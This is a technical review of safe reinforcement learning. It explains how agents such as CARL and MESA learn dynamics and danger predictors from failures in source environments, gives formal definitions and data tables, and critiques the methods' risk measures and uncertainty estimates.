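# Learning safety from unsafe transitions in several environments with model-based reinforcement learning

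## The problem and the tools it uses

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to act well in an environment by trial and error. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard goal as finding a policy (a rule that picks an action in each situation) that maximises the expected sum of rewards. Outside a simulator, the agent's errors can do real damage, for example when a car hits a wall. Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of the field that tries to keep such failures rare. One approach is to let the agent fail where failure does little damage. The agent trains in several simulators or test rigs (the source environments), records its crashes and falls, and learns from those records to predict how things move and which movements end badly. It then uses these predictions in a new environment where failure does more damage (the target environment).

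An agent learns what is dangerous from examples of danger, but every example it gathers in the real setting is itself a failure. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot near a wall. The robot can turn away in time if it can estimate its chance of a collision, but a good estimate takes a lot of data on unsafe behaviour, and gathering that data by hitting walls causes the collisions the estimate is meant to prevent.

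One remedy is to collect the failures beforehand. In *Recovery RL* (2020), the robot starts with recorded violations that people produced with hand-designed controllers or under supervision, so that it has fewer uncontrolled ones later. Luo and colleagues object that these records have to come from the environment in which the robot will work, which may be impractical if violations there are expensive. Conditions also change as batteries lose voltage and joints wear out, so a manoeuvre that was safe last month may no longer be safe.

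Recent work still has to deal with a shortage of unsafe data. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses high-stakes settings, where datasets contain few or no unsafe samples. Its method uses a language model to turn written knowledge about unsafe states into a cost function, then generates imaginary violations with a learned model of the dynamics. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) infers the constraint from expert behaviour alone. On five simulated control tasks, its agents committed 35% to 97% fewer violations than agents trained with a rival method that also learned from 200,000 suboptimal transitions. Both methods replace real failures with another source of knowledge, while training across several environments still uses real failures but changes where they happen.

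### Two phases and a rental car

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) introduces its system, CARL, with the example of an experienced driver in a rental car. She does not know how sharply this car brakes or how wide it is, but she knows that cars differ in these ways and roughly what happens when drivers misjudge them. So she drives slowly, takes wide turns and watches how the car responds, and within minutes she is driving normally.

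CARL divides the same process into two phases. In pretraining, the agent practises in varied source environments. Reaching an unsafe state, such as a car touching the edge of the road, generally does not end the episode, so the agent can keep collecting data. In adaptation, the agent enters a target environment whose dynamics are new to it, and an unsafe state ends the episode immediately. The agent chooses its actions cautiously, adds each new observation to its data and retrains its model, which should improve its predictions. In the driving task, the practice cars are between 0.05 and 0.1 wide in the simulator's units, and the target cars are up to 0.20 wide, twice the width of the widest practice car.

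*Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* counts any practice facility as a source environment, whether it is a simulator, a room full of robot arms or a test track for self-driving cars. A simulator's advantage is that it can produce a year of experience in an hour.

Zhang and colleagues proposed an earlier version, risk-averse domain adaptation (RADA), in 2019. RADA already had both steps. In the target environment, it chose the action whose worst predicted outcome was the least bad (a maximin rule). They tested it on a driving task with vehicles of different sizes. CARL uses less extreme measures of risk and adds tests on pole balancing, running and ball handling.

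### Decision processes with something hidden

The formal frame for all this is the Markov decision process (MDP). As Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, set it out, an MDP has five parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s'|s,a)$, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. The transition function gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The process is "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. The agent tries to maximise

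$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now.

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris then add a hidden parameter $z$ for whatever differs between one car and the next, or one baseball bat and the next, so the transition function becomes $T(s'|s,a,z)$. They assume that $z$ stays fixed throughout a task, and that the task is an ordinary MDP once $z$ is fixed. An agent with a new bat therefore has to work out only one small quantity, $z$, and can keep the rest of what it knows about swinging.

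They tested this on carts that balance a pole, varying the pole's mass and length. The model was given 50 observations from one cart, plus older data from several carts. Its squared error in predicting the pole's angular acceleration was about a fifteenth of that of a model trained on the 50 observations alone, and about a sixth of that of a model that pooled old and new data without distinguishing between carts. So the older data helped, and it helped more when the model accounted for differences between the carts.

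In MESA, the hidden parameter changes only the dynamics, and the set of unsafe states is the same in every environment. In CARL, it can change both the dynamics and the set of unsafe states. For example, the same position on the road can be safe for a narrow car and a collision for a wide one, but the driving agent observes its position, velocity and steering angle and not its width.

An ordinary MDP also has a more basic limitation for safety: there is only one number to maximise, so enough reward can always pay for a crash. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car with its wheels on the kerb, which may earn a high reward for cutting round a corner even though the designer considers it unacceptable. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) counts the cost separately and puts a limit on it. In MESA's version a function $C(s)$ equals 1 if the state is unsafe and 0 otherwise, $Q_{\text{risk}}^{\pi}$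 is the discounted chance that policy $\pi$ will reach an unsafe state in future, and the agent looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\{R^{\pi} : Q_{\text{risk}}^{\pi} \le \epsilon_{\text{risk}}\}.$$

In words, among the policies whose risk stays below $\epsilon_{\text{risk}}$, take the one with the highest expected reward $R^{\pi}$. The designer chooses $\epsilon_{\text{risk}}$.

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, use a constrained hidden-parameter MDP, which combines a hidden parameter, a separate cost and a limit on the average cost per step. They say that research on adapting to hidden changes has been largely separate from research on enforcing cost limits. That seems fair, though CARL and MESA had each tried to do both at once.

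### Planning with a learned model

Model-free methods adjust the agent's policy directly from experience, while model-based methods first learn to predict what an action will do and then use the predictions to choose actions. CARL builds on PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), a model-based method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS for a single environment, with no separate notion of safety.

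1. The agent acts at random for one trial and records each step as a state, an action and a next state.
2. It trains an ensemble of five neural networks on the records. Each network gets its own resampled copy of the data, and each outputs a bell curve over possible next states instead of a single guess.
3. From the current state, the planner draws a batch of candidate action sequences. CARL's driving agent draws 400 at a time, each 25 steps long.
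4. For each candidate the planner starts a set of particles, which are simulated futures, at the current state. Chua and colleagues found 20 enough. A network predicts a bell curve for a particle's next state, the planner samples one state from it and feeds that state back in, and so on to the end of the sequence.
5. The planner adds up the predicted reward $r^i$ along each particle $i$. The mean over all $N$ particles is the action score of the sequence $A$:

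$$R(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r^i.$$

6. The planner keeps the best-scoring candidates (40 of the 400 in the driving task), draws new ones close to them and scores those in turn. This evolutionary search goes by the name of the cross-entropy method.
7. The agent executes only the first action of the winning sequence, records what happened and plans again from the state it has actually reached. After each trial it retrains the networks on the enlarged dataset.

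The agent plans 25 steps, executes only the first, and then replans from the state it observes. Small errors in a learned model compound when its predictions are used as its next inputs. Replanning at every step clears the accumulated error because each plan starts from an observed state.

On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, PETS needed an eighth as many samples as Soft Actor-Critic, a strong model-free method, and 1/125 as many as Proximal Policy Optimization, another model-free method. This matters for safety because, in a target environment where failures are serious, every extra trial is another chance to fail. However, PETS takes a lot of computing time. *Residual Policy Learning* (2018) reports that it was too slow to serve as a starting policy in that work, and instead uses a table of stored actions for 500 states, which ran 100 to 1,000 times faster and performed only slightly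 worse.

Because the action score is a mean, it can favor an action that some of the networks predict will end in a crash. In an example with invented numbers, a car approaches a corner, and the planner compares a tight turn with a wide one using 20 particles, four for each of five networks. Four networks predict that the tight turn succeeds and earns 100, while the fifth predicts that the car hits the edge of the road and earns 0. The tight turn scores (16 × 100 + 4 × 0) / 20 = 80, the same as an action guaranteed to earn 80. The wide turn is slower, but all 20 particles complete it, and it scores 70. PETS therefore chooses the tight turn.

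### Noise in the world and gaps in the data

Chua and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world, such as sensor noise or a gust of wind, and no amount of data removes it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing data and would vanish if the data were unlimited. In PETS, the width of each network's bell curve represents aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement between networks represents epistemic uncertainty. The planner can separate the two if each particle stays with one network throughout. The average spread among particles of the same network then measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread between the networks' averages measures epistemic uncertainty. At the corner in the example above, the networks disagree but particles of the same network all agree, so the uncertainty is entirely epistemic.

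Representing both kinds of uncertainty improved ordinary task performance. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on every task Chua and colleagues tried except the simple cart-pole, and a single network that made point predictions did worst.

A hidden parameter makes the distinction somewhat less clear. Suppose a network trains on records from many cars without being told their widths. The same state and action lead to different results in different cars, and more records of the same kind will not narrow the spread, so car width looks like noise during training. In the target environment there is only one car, and the agent can learn its width. Zhang and colleagues class this uncertainty as epistemic, which is right for the agent in its new car, but the networks may well represent part of it in their bell curves rather than in their disagreement. This probably does little harm to a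 score based on particles, since the particles carry both kinds of spread, but a method that measured risk by disagreement alone could miss some of the uncertainty.

Chua and colleagues found that a network's predicted variance can take any value on inputs unlike its training data, and that in practice it sometimes fell to zero or grew towards infinity. To fix this, they keep the variance between the lowest and highest values found in training. This prevents extreme variances, but the variance can still be wrong for a car twice as wide as any the network has seen.

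### Coping with variety and being careful

Training across many environments predates CARL. Domain randomisation varies a simulator's settings during training so that a single policy learns to cope with the whole range, in the hope that the real environment falls within it. The policy can then be adapted to a particular environment. In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), the first stage draws the stiffness and damping of a robot's joints from between 10 and 1,000 and adds 20% noise to its observations. The second stage continues training on one target at a time, real or realistically simulated, with ten updates of ten episodes each.

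Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their setting closely follows domain randomisation. The difference is in how the agent behaves when it reaches the target environment. A fixed policy without memory drives the rental car the same way in its first minute as in its tenth. CARL's planner maximises the mean reward in the source environments, where a crash does little harm and provides useful information, then switches to a risk-averse score in the target. This can change the agent's behaviour without changing the networks. In one driving comparison, both planners started from the same moment with identical weights. The ordinary planner clipped the corner, while the cautious one drove more slowly, took a wider turn and got round.

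To turn PETS into an agent of this sort, a designer has to decide how to predict danger and how that prediction should affect the choice of action. CARL trains a danger predictor alongside its dynamics model, using safety labels on the states in the source environments. *Learning to Be Cautious* argues that building task-specific safety information into a system is error-prone and burdens the people who have to supply it, and proposes that agents learn for themselves when to be cautious. The prediction can lower the reward, in which case the agent may still choose a dangerous action if its reward is high enough, or it can be a separate risk estimate that blocks an action whatever the reward.

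## Collecting and labelling unsafe transitions

CARL's danger predictor can learn only from failures that someone has allowed to happen and recorded. Each record contains a state, an action and the next state, as in PETS, plus a label marking the next state as safe or unsafe. The records' usefulness depends on decisions the designer makes before collecting any, starting with the choice of source environments.

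### What to vary, and how widely

Zhang and colleagues vary one thing per task and pick its value at random before each pretraining episode.

| Task | What varies | Source environments | Target environments | Unsafe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | Pole length | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 | Pole falls below the cart, or cart leaves the rail |
| Driving | Car width | 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.075, 0.1, 0.125, 0.15, 0.175, 0.20 | Car touches the edge of the road |
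| Ball handling | Size of two balls in a robotic hand | 0.026 to 0.027 | 0.0255, 0.0265, 0.0275, 0.028, 0.0285, 0.029 | A ball drops |
| Half-cheetah | Which joint has no power | One joint at random | Front foot, which always works in the sources | Head touches the floor |

How far a target lies from the sources depends on how one measures it. The longest target pole is about three times as long as the longest source pole, and the widest target car is twice as wide as the widest source car, but the largest target ball is only 7% bigger than the largest source ball. However, the source balls span a very narrow range of sizes, so the largest target ball, like the widest target car, lies beyond its source range by twice the width of that range. The longest target pole lies beyond its range by more than four times the width. Neither measure applies to the disabled joint, because no scale runs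 from a robot with a disabled back foot to one with a disabled front foot.

MESA uses the same range of source pole lengths, with a single target length of 1.0. It also cuts the power to one joint of the half-cheetah and of the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. In two navigation tasks, it changes the coefficients that determine how a point moves in response to the agent's actions.

In *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) vary the environment during adaptation rather than during practice. In the cart-pole task, their system, CASRL, practises without safety limits in one simulated environment, where the pole is 0.6 metres long and the pole and cart each weigh 0.6 kg. During adaptation all three values vary between 0.2 and 1.0, and the safety limits apply. In their other task a robot arm brings medicine to a patient's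 mouth and must not touch the patient, who keeps still during practice and moves during adaptation. CASRL's early failures therefore all come from one environment, and the agent starts to learn how environments differ only during adaptation, when failures matter, whereas a CARL agent learns this during practice, when failures do little harm.

None of these papers compares narrow source ranges with wide ones, so there is little evidence on how wide a range should be. A wider range is more likely to include the target. But an agent that has seen very different cars probably has more possibilities to guard against when it starts driving a new one.

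### What happens after a failure

An episode that continues after a fall can yield hundreds of unsafe transitions, rather than at most one if the fall ends it. For the Ant, a state is unsafe if the torso touches the floor. Each of MESA's source datasets for the Ant contains about 113,000 unsafe transitions from 400 episodes of 1,000 steps, or roughly 280 per episode. Ending each episode at the first contact would have left at most 400 per dataset.

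A single accident can produce many of these 113,000 records, because a robot lying on the floor stays in an unsafe state step after step. The records of those steps look much alike. Transitions from a safe state to an unsafe one are fewer and probably more useful for prediction. Continuing the episode after a failure also produces records of how the agent recovers, which are missing if the episode stops at the fall.

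CARL ends episodes at a failure in the target environment. For the ball task, it also ends them at a failure in the source environments, because continuing would mean putting the balls back into the hand. The data would then contain a jump from the floor to the palm that doesn't reflect how balls move.

A cautious operator may stop the robot before it fails, which protects the hardware but keeps the failure out of the data. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* describes a robot moving towards an obstacle when somebody intervenes. The last recorded state is safe, since there has been no contact, but without the intervention the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. The paper calls such states "safe-yet-infeasible" because they satisfy the constraint now, but no action can prevent a violation within the next few steps. A learner trained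 only on the records will treat them as ordinary safe states.

### Who acts

CARL begins with a random controller, which runs for one trial in one source environment (two trials in the driving task). The reward-maximising planner then chooses the actions, and CARL retrains its models on the growing dataset before each episode. The pole-balancing agent collects 50 episodes this way, and the driving and half-cheetah agents collect 100 each.

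A car that steers at random probably fails close to where it starts. A planner trying to reach the goal gets as far as the corner and misjudges the turn, where an agent in the target environment is also likely to cut in. But the planner rarely visits places that offer no reward, so the data contain few failures from them. Zhang and colleagues saw this problem when they made the driving agent extremely cautious by lowering the threshold at which it predicts a failure. The agent often would not take the turn, and it occasionally hit other stretches of the road edge that it had not encountered in training.

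MESA learns from fixed datasets. For pole balancing, the half-cheetah and the Ant, Luo and colleagues train a Soft Actor-Critic agent in each source environment and, partway through training, save its replay buffer, which holds the steps it has taken so far. The buffer therefore mixes clumsy early behaviour with more competent later behaviour. For the navigation tasks, they describe a random policy in the main text, but they write in the appendix that a partly trained agent collected the source data for every task.

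An operator may already have accident logs from earlier robots, and can use them as a fixed dataset to learn from without causing new accidents. But the learner cannot collect data that the logs lack, and it may need a lot of logged data. MESA uses 1,600 source episodes on the half-cheetah, while CARL uses 101 on its version of the task.

### Where the labels come from

CASRL needs no labels, because Chen and colleagues assume the designer knows the safe states and actions in advance. In the pole task, for example, the pole's angle must stay between −10° and 225°. The system predicts the next angle and compares it with those limits, so it doesn't need a danger predictor. This works when the designer can write the limits in terms of quantities the agent observes.

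CARL and MESA use a label for each state. These labels are easy to get in a simulator, where the program can check for contact at every step, but on a physical test rig they require a sensor or a person watching. The version of CARL that expresses safety through the reward uses only the task's existing reward and no labels, so a crash counts as bad only if it lowers that reward.

When nobody can state the constraint, the system has to infer it, and it can do so from demonstrations by an expert who does the task safely. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026), the agent sees the rewards but not the constraints or any cost. A discriminator, a network that learns to tell demonstrated states from others, estimates the probability that a state belongs among the demonstrated ones. The algorithm, SafeQIL,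 uses this estimate as its measure of safety.

Some earlier work multiplied such probabilities along a whole trajectory, which heavily penalizes long trajectories. If each of 100 steps has a probability of 0.99, the product is only about 0.37. Papadopoulos and Vouros assess each state separately, so an agent in a doubtful state can still benefit from an action that leads back to a familiar one, and can learn to recover. But experts also do not visit many harmless states because they have no reason to, and a discriminator cannot directly distinguish those states from dangerous ones.

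Another approach asks people to compare trajectories. In Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, the data consist of pairs of trajectories, a judgement of which one is preferable, and a label that marks each whole trajectory as safe or unsafe. A standard way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. Here it gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ as

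$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\hat{C}(\tau_2) - \hat{C}(\tau_1)\big),$$

where $\hat{C}$ is the learned total cost of a trajectory and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The cheaper $\tau_1$ is relative to $\tau_2$, the more likely people are to prefer it.

Li and colleagues object that this model learns the order of the costs well but may get their sizes wrong, which matters because a safety limit usually applies to the average cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight runs out of ten cost 0, one costs 2 and one costs 30. The average is 3.2, which breaks a limit of 1. A model that assigns costs of 2 and 4 to the two bad runs has the order right, but its average is 0.6, so the policy appears safe. Very large costs are common in safety problems because one failure often leads to others. For instance, a robot that has hit an obstacle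 is likely to fail again soon afterwards.

Their remedy, which they call a dead zone, is to push the learned cost of an unsafe trajectory above a margin $\delta$ during training. Ordinary training only pushes it above the safety threshold, which they set at 0. They prove that, from the same starting point, training with the margin always gives unsafe trajectories a higher cost than training without it. The proof does not show that the increase is the right size, so the choice of $\delta$ still matters. Whole trajectories are easier to label than single states, but their labels do not show at which step things went wrong.

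### When the unsafe states themselves change

MESA assumes that the same states are unsafe in every environment, which is reasonable for the half-cheetah. Having its head on the floor is unsafe whichever joint has lost power, though the movements that put it there differ. A label from one environment is therefore correct in all the others, and only the predictions of motion have to adapt.

The assumption fails in CARL's driving task. Suppose the recorded position is the car's centre, and the car is parallel to the edge with its centre 0.06 away. The widest practice car extends 0.05 to either side and stays clear of the edge, but a target car 0.20 wide extends 0.10 and is already over it. All the source labels for that position are therefore "safe", which is wrong for the target car.

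This is more serious than missing data. When a position is absent from the training data, the ensemble's predictions may disagree, and the disagreement can serve as a warning. Here the position appears many times in the training data, which gives the networks a good basis for agreeing that it is safe. Zhang and colleagues report that the danger predictor assigns higher probabilities of failure to states closer to the edge, which might leave some margin for a wider car. Otherwise the agent has to rely on new records from the target environment.

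Luo and colleagues depart from their assumption in one illustration. It uses a maze where the gaps in the walls move between environments, so a position inside a gap in one maze can be inside a wall in another.

### How many failures MESA's data contain

Luo and colleagues give the number of unsafe transitions in each of their datasets. The percentages below are calculated from their figures, several of which are approximate.

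| Task | Source datasets | Transitions in each | Unsafe in each | Target transitions | Unsafe in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 20–25 | 10,000 | 680 (7%) | 100 | 15 (15%) |
| Navigation 2 | 20–25 | 10,000 | 1,200 (12%) | 200 | 36 (18%) |
| Pole balancing | 20 | 20,000 | 4,500 (23%) | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |
| Half-cheetah | 4 | 400,000 | 14,000 (4%) | 40,000 | 2,400 (6%) |
| Ant | 3 | 400,000 | 113,000 (28%) | 40,000 | 11,200 (28%) |

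According to the counts in the MESA paper, violations are a minority in every source dataset, and a small minority on the half-cheetah. The paper nevertheless describes these datasets as consisting largely of violations, and gives this as a reason to expect MESA's risk estimate to be pessimistic at first.

The last two columns matter for the claim that the agent learns about danger outside the target environment. Before MESA starts to learn its task in the target environment, it receives a dataset that a random policy collected there, in episodes that continue after a violation. For the half-cheetah, about 2,400 of the 40,000 transitions in this dataset are unsafe. Violations end episodes only during the online learning that follows, and the violation counts that Luo and colleagues plot for MESA cover only that phase. CARL starts in the target environment with only source data, so its failure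 counts include every failure in the target environment.

The 2,400 unsafe transitions probably come from far fewer falls, for the same reason as with the Ant. MESA also works with less data. On the half-cheetah, Luo and colleagues reduced the target dataset to 10,000 transitions, or ten episodes, and performance hardly dropped. At the same rate of violations, that dataset would contain about 600 unsafe transitions. With an eighth or a sixteenth of the original data, performance got clearly worse. An operator who already has a log from the damaged robot can use it without causing more failures. Collecting those ten episodes by sending random commands to a real robot, however, would cause the failures that the method is supposed to prevent.

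### Making a few failures go further

When unsafe records are rare, a model can reach a low average error while predicting them badly. CASRL's dynamics model trains by predicting some records (the targets) from others taken in the same environment (the context). To make the model predict the unsafe records, Chen and colleagues first place all of those in a batch among the targets, then fill the remaining places in both sets with safe records drawn at random.

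Suppose, with invented numbers, that a batch has 1,000 records, 20 of them unsafe, and that the model has to predict 100 of the 1,000. A random draw would include two unsafe records on average. CASRL's rule includes all 20, so errors on unsafe records count about ten times as much.

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on the feeding robot by measuring the squared error of one-step predictions. The error fell in the unsafe region and did not change in the safe region, which supports their explanation that a model trained on random draws is biased towards the safe data. The test is limited because it covers one task and does not measure whether better predictions led to fewer violations. The rule might also suit CASRL better than CARL. CARL's danger predictor, trained on so many unsafe records, would tend to overestimate how often failures happen, whereas CASRL predicts motion and compares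 the result with known limits.

Reweighting does not help when there are almost no unsafe transitions. PROCO, the method in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, needs at most 100 of them, plus a large set of safe transitions and a written description of the constraint.

1. A language model reads the description and writes a short program that labels states as safe or unsafe. Its instructions are to be somewhat stricter than the description.
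2. PROCO tests the program on the recorded data. The program should flag all of the unsafe samples and between 10% and 30% of the safe ones. If it misses either target, the language model receives the result and tries again, up to ten times.
3. PROCO trains seven dynamics models on the safe data and keeps the best five.
4. Starting from recorded states, it simulates one step ahead with some noise added to the action, and keeps only the steps that the program labels as unsafe. These become the additional unsafe samples.
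5. It also relabels the original data with the program, and then trains a policy with an existing method for learning from fixed data.

One task description defines being within 0.3 metres of a hazard as unsafe. The first program used that distance for hazards and flagged only 2% of the safe data. The second used 0.6 metres and a wider margin around pillars, and flagged 40%. The third used 0.45 metres. In a walking task with a speed limit, the first program set its threshold 5% below the limit and still missed two of the 100 unsafe samples. Speed is recorded at the end of a step, and the robot may have been faster during the step. The final program used a margin of 15%.

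PROCO uses a single environment, so its data and final policy share the same dynamics. The written description could probably also be used for a robot with worn joints, because the forbidden distance stays the same. For a car of unknown width, it would have the same problem as CASRL's fixed limits.

The paper tests PROCO on 17 simulated tasks. The researchers removed the unsafe samples from the data, except for the 100 used to check the program. Adding PROCO to FISOR, an existing method for fixed data, reduced the average normalised cost from 10.70 to 0.60. A cost of 1 or less counts as safe, though it can still include violations. FISOR was safe on none of the tasks alone and on 15 with PROCO. Adding PROCO to two other methods raised the number of safe tasks from one to 12 for CAPS and from two to eight for LSPC.

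The agents also received much less reward. With FISOR, the average fell from 0.50 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 is the worst return in the dataset and 1 is the best. In two tasks where a car has to press buttons, the combined method did no better than the worst recorded run. Some of the added safety may therefore come from agents hardly attempting the task.

The feedback on the program seems to matter a good deal. The average cost was 1.45 with no rounds of feedback and 0.60 with up to ten. Leaving out the instruction to be strict raised the average cost to 1.51. When the researchers restored 10% of the unsafe data, FISOR alone still had an average cost of about 7, compared with about 0.75 for FISOR combined with PROCO. When they restored all of it, PROCO still improved safety but lowered reward, which the paper describes as a trade-off.

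## Training one model to predict motion and danger across environments

CARL trains a single set of networks on the records from all its source environments. Each network predicts a bell curve over next states, as in PETS, and the probability that the step ends in an unsafe state. Zhang and colleagues write these as two functions, the dynamics model $f$ and the danger predictor $g$. In their implementation, each network computes both, because they add the safety label to the state that PETS already predicts.

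### The pretraining loop

1. CARL sets up the networks and runs a random controller in one source environment, which gives it a first small dataset.
2. It draws a source environment at random, with every value of the hidden parameter $z$ equally likely. In the pole task this might be a pole of length 0.63. The simulator uses that length, but the agent never receives it and the records do not contain it.
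3. It trains the networks on the whole dataset, which mixes steps from every environment so far.
4. At each time step the PETS planner chooses the action, with the mean predicted reward as its score.
5. The agent stores the step as $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, w_{t+1})$, where the label $w_{t+1}$ is 1 if the next state is unsafe and 0 otherwise.
6. When the episode ends, CARL goes back to step 2 and draws another environment.

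The danger predictor learns throughout this phase but affects the agent's actions only in the target environment. In every task except the half-cheetah, $z$ comes from a continuous range, so the agent almost never encounters the same pole or car twice. Fifty episodes of pole balancing, for example, cover about fifty pole lengths.

| Setting | Pole balancing | Driving | Half-cheetah | Ball handling |
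|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks in the ensemble | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Hidden layers in each network | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Units in each layer | 500 | 200 | 200 | 500 |
| Steps in each plan | 25 | 25 | 10 | 8 |
| Passes over the data at each retraining | 5 | 5 | 10 | 40 |

PETS could not solve the ball task, so for that task Zhang and colleagues built CARL on PDDM, another planning method, whose networks predict a single next state instead of a bell curve. They did not tune these settings much and think better ones probably exist.

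### What the networks learn to output

Training minimises the sum of two losses. For a record with next state $s'$ and label $w$, a network that outputs a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and a danger probability $c$, has the loss

$$(\mu - s')^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mu - s') + \log\det\Sigma \;-\; \big[w\log c + (1-w)\log(1-c)\big].$$

The terms before the bracket are the state loss that Chua and colleagues use in PETS. It divides the squared error by the predicted variance, then adds a penalty that grows with the variance. In one dimension, an error of 2 gives a loss of 4 with a variance of 1, about 2.4 with a variance of 4, and about 3.0 with a variance of 16. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, so a network that keeps missing by about the same amount, for whatever reason, learns to predict a standard deviation of about that size.

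The bracketed term is the binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions. A prediction of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.51 if the state turns out safe and 0.92 if it turns out unsafe. If the data contain ten records with the same state and action, four of them unsafe, their total loss is lowest when the network outputs 0.4. The danger probability is therefore the observed frequency of unsafe outcomes across all the source environments that contributed records of that situation.

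Zhang and colleagues add the two losses without weighting them, though they mention that other weightings might work better. Their model predicts danger from the current state and action, not from the predicted next state. An error in the motion forecast therefore cannot affect the danger forecast for the same step, but it can affect those for later steps in a plan, which are based on predicted states.

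### Counting votes

To score a plan, CARL converts each network's danger probability into a vote. A network votes "unsafe" if its probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.5 after also trying 0.25 and 0.75. The danger of a step is the share of the networks that vote "unsafe", and the danger of an action sequence $A$ is the sum of those shares over the $H$ planned steps:

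$$g(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{j=1}^{|E|} \mathbf{1}\big[c_j(s_{i-1},a_{i-1}) > \beta\big],$$

where $|E|$ is the number of networks and the bold 1 equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose five networks predict that a step is unsafe with probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Three of them exceed 0.5, so the step's danger is 0.6, close to the mean probability of 0.52. But if all five networks predict 0.4, the danger is 0 because no prediction exceeds 0.5. Over a plan of 25 such steps, the total danger would be 0, while the mean probabilities would add up to 10. If all five networks predict 0.6, the step's danger is 1.

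The paper defines $g(A)$ inconsistently. The main text describes it as the ensemble's mean probability, summed along the path, while the appendix uses the vote. The two definitions agree when the networks are confident but differ in cases like the one above.

One advantage of the vote is that its threshold removes small stray probabilities. If CARL summed means instead, a stray probability of 0.02 at each of twenty-five steps would add up to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues justify the vote by assuming that the spread of predictions across the ensemble approximates the true probability of a failure. This requires the networks to disagree where the danger is uncertain. If they all output the same number, the vote share can only be 0 or 1, and it switches when that number crosses $\beta$.

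### What the sum measures

Zhang and colleagues call $g(A)$ the predicted probability of catastrophic failure, but it can be as high as 25 for a 25-step plan, so it is not a probability. Suppose for the moment that each step's share were the true chance of being in an unsafe state at that step. The sum would then be the expected number of unsafe steps, and it would be at least as large as the chance of any failure at all:

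$$P(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{H} P(s_i \text{ unsafe}).$$

The bound is looser when the same futures are unsafe at several steps. For example, five steps with a danger of 0.2 each give a bound of 1. If the same fifth of the futures is unsafe at all five steps, the chance of any failure is only 0.2. If the steps are independent, it is about 0.67. It reaches 1 only if a different fifth of the futures is unsafe at each step.

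The sum also depends on how long a failure lasts. Source episodes continue after a failure, so the model can learn that a robot on the floor tends to stay there. A fall at step 3 of a 25-step plan can then add as much as 23 to the sum, while a fall at step 24 adds at most 2. In the target environment, either fall ends the episode and counts as a single failure. The planner will therefore favor plans that postpone a fall, which is probably useful because it replans at every step and may find a way to avoid the fall.

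Zhang and colleagues connect the sum to constrained decision processes. They write a limit on the chance that at least one state is unsafe as $\sum_i P(s_i \text{ unsafe}) \le K$, "with a large constant K". The inequality limits that chance only if $K$ is below 1, since no probability exceeds 1. Votes do not satisfy even the loose bound, because five networks that each output 0.4 give a sum of 0 for a step that may well end in a crash.

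### Whether the ensemble captures uncertainty about a new environment

Zhang and colleagues argue that the model has to capture epistemic uncertainty about the next environment, because $z$ is hidden. But the networks can model differences between cars as noise, and the state loss then does nothing to make their predictions differ.

Consider an invented case. With a certain steering command, half of the practice cars move 2 cm sideways per step and the other half move 4 cm, with no randomness in either. A network that does not know which car it is in minimises its loss by predicting 3 cm with a standard deviation of 1 cm. All five networks learn this from enough data. In the terms that Chua and colleagues use, the aleatoric variance is 1 and the epistemic variance is 0, even though every bit of the variation comes from not knowing the car. In symbols, the variance that a network learns from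 pooled data is

$$\mathrm{Var}(s') = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{Var}(s'\mid z)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_z\big(\mathbb{E}[s'\mid z]\big),$$

where the last term comes from the differences between environments. The bell curve also peaks at 3 cm, which no car does. Chua and colleagues consider a bell curve reasonable when the randomness has a single peak, and a population of robots that each have a different dead joint may well have several.

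Resampling the data for each network does little to make the networks' disagreement reflect differences between cars. Any one step has about a 37% chance of being absent from a network's copy of the data, but the chance that all 100 steps of an episode are absent is effectively zero, so every network trains on every environment. The disagreement would reflect differences between cars if each network received its own selection of whole environments, but CARL does not do this.

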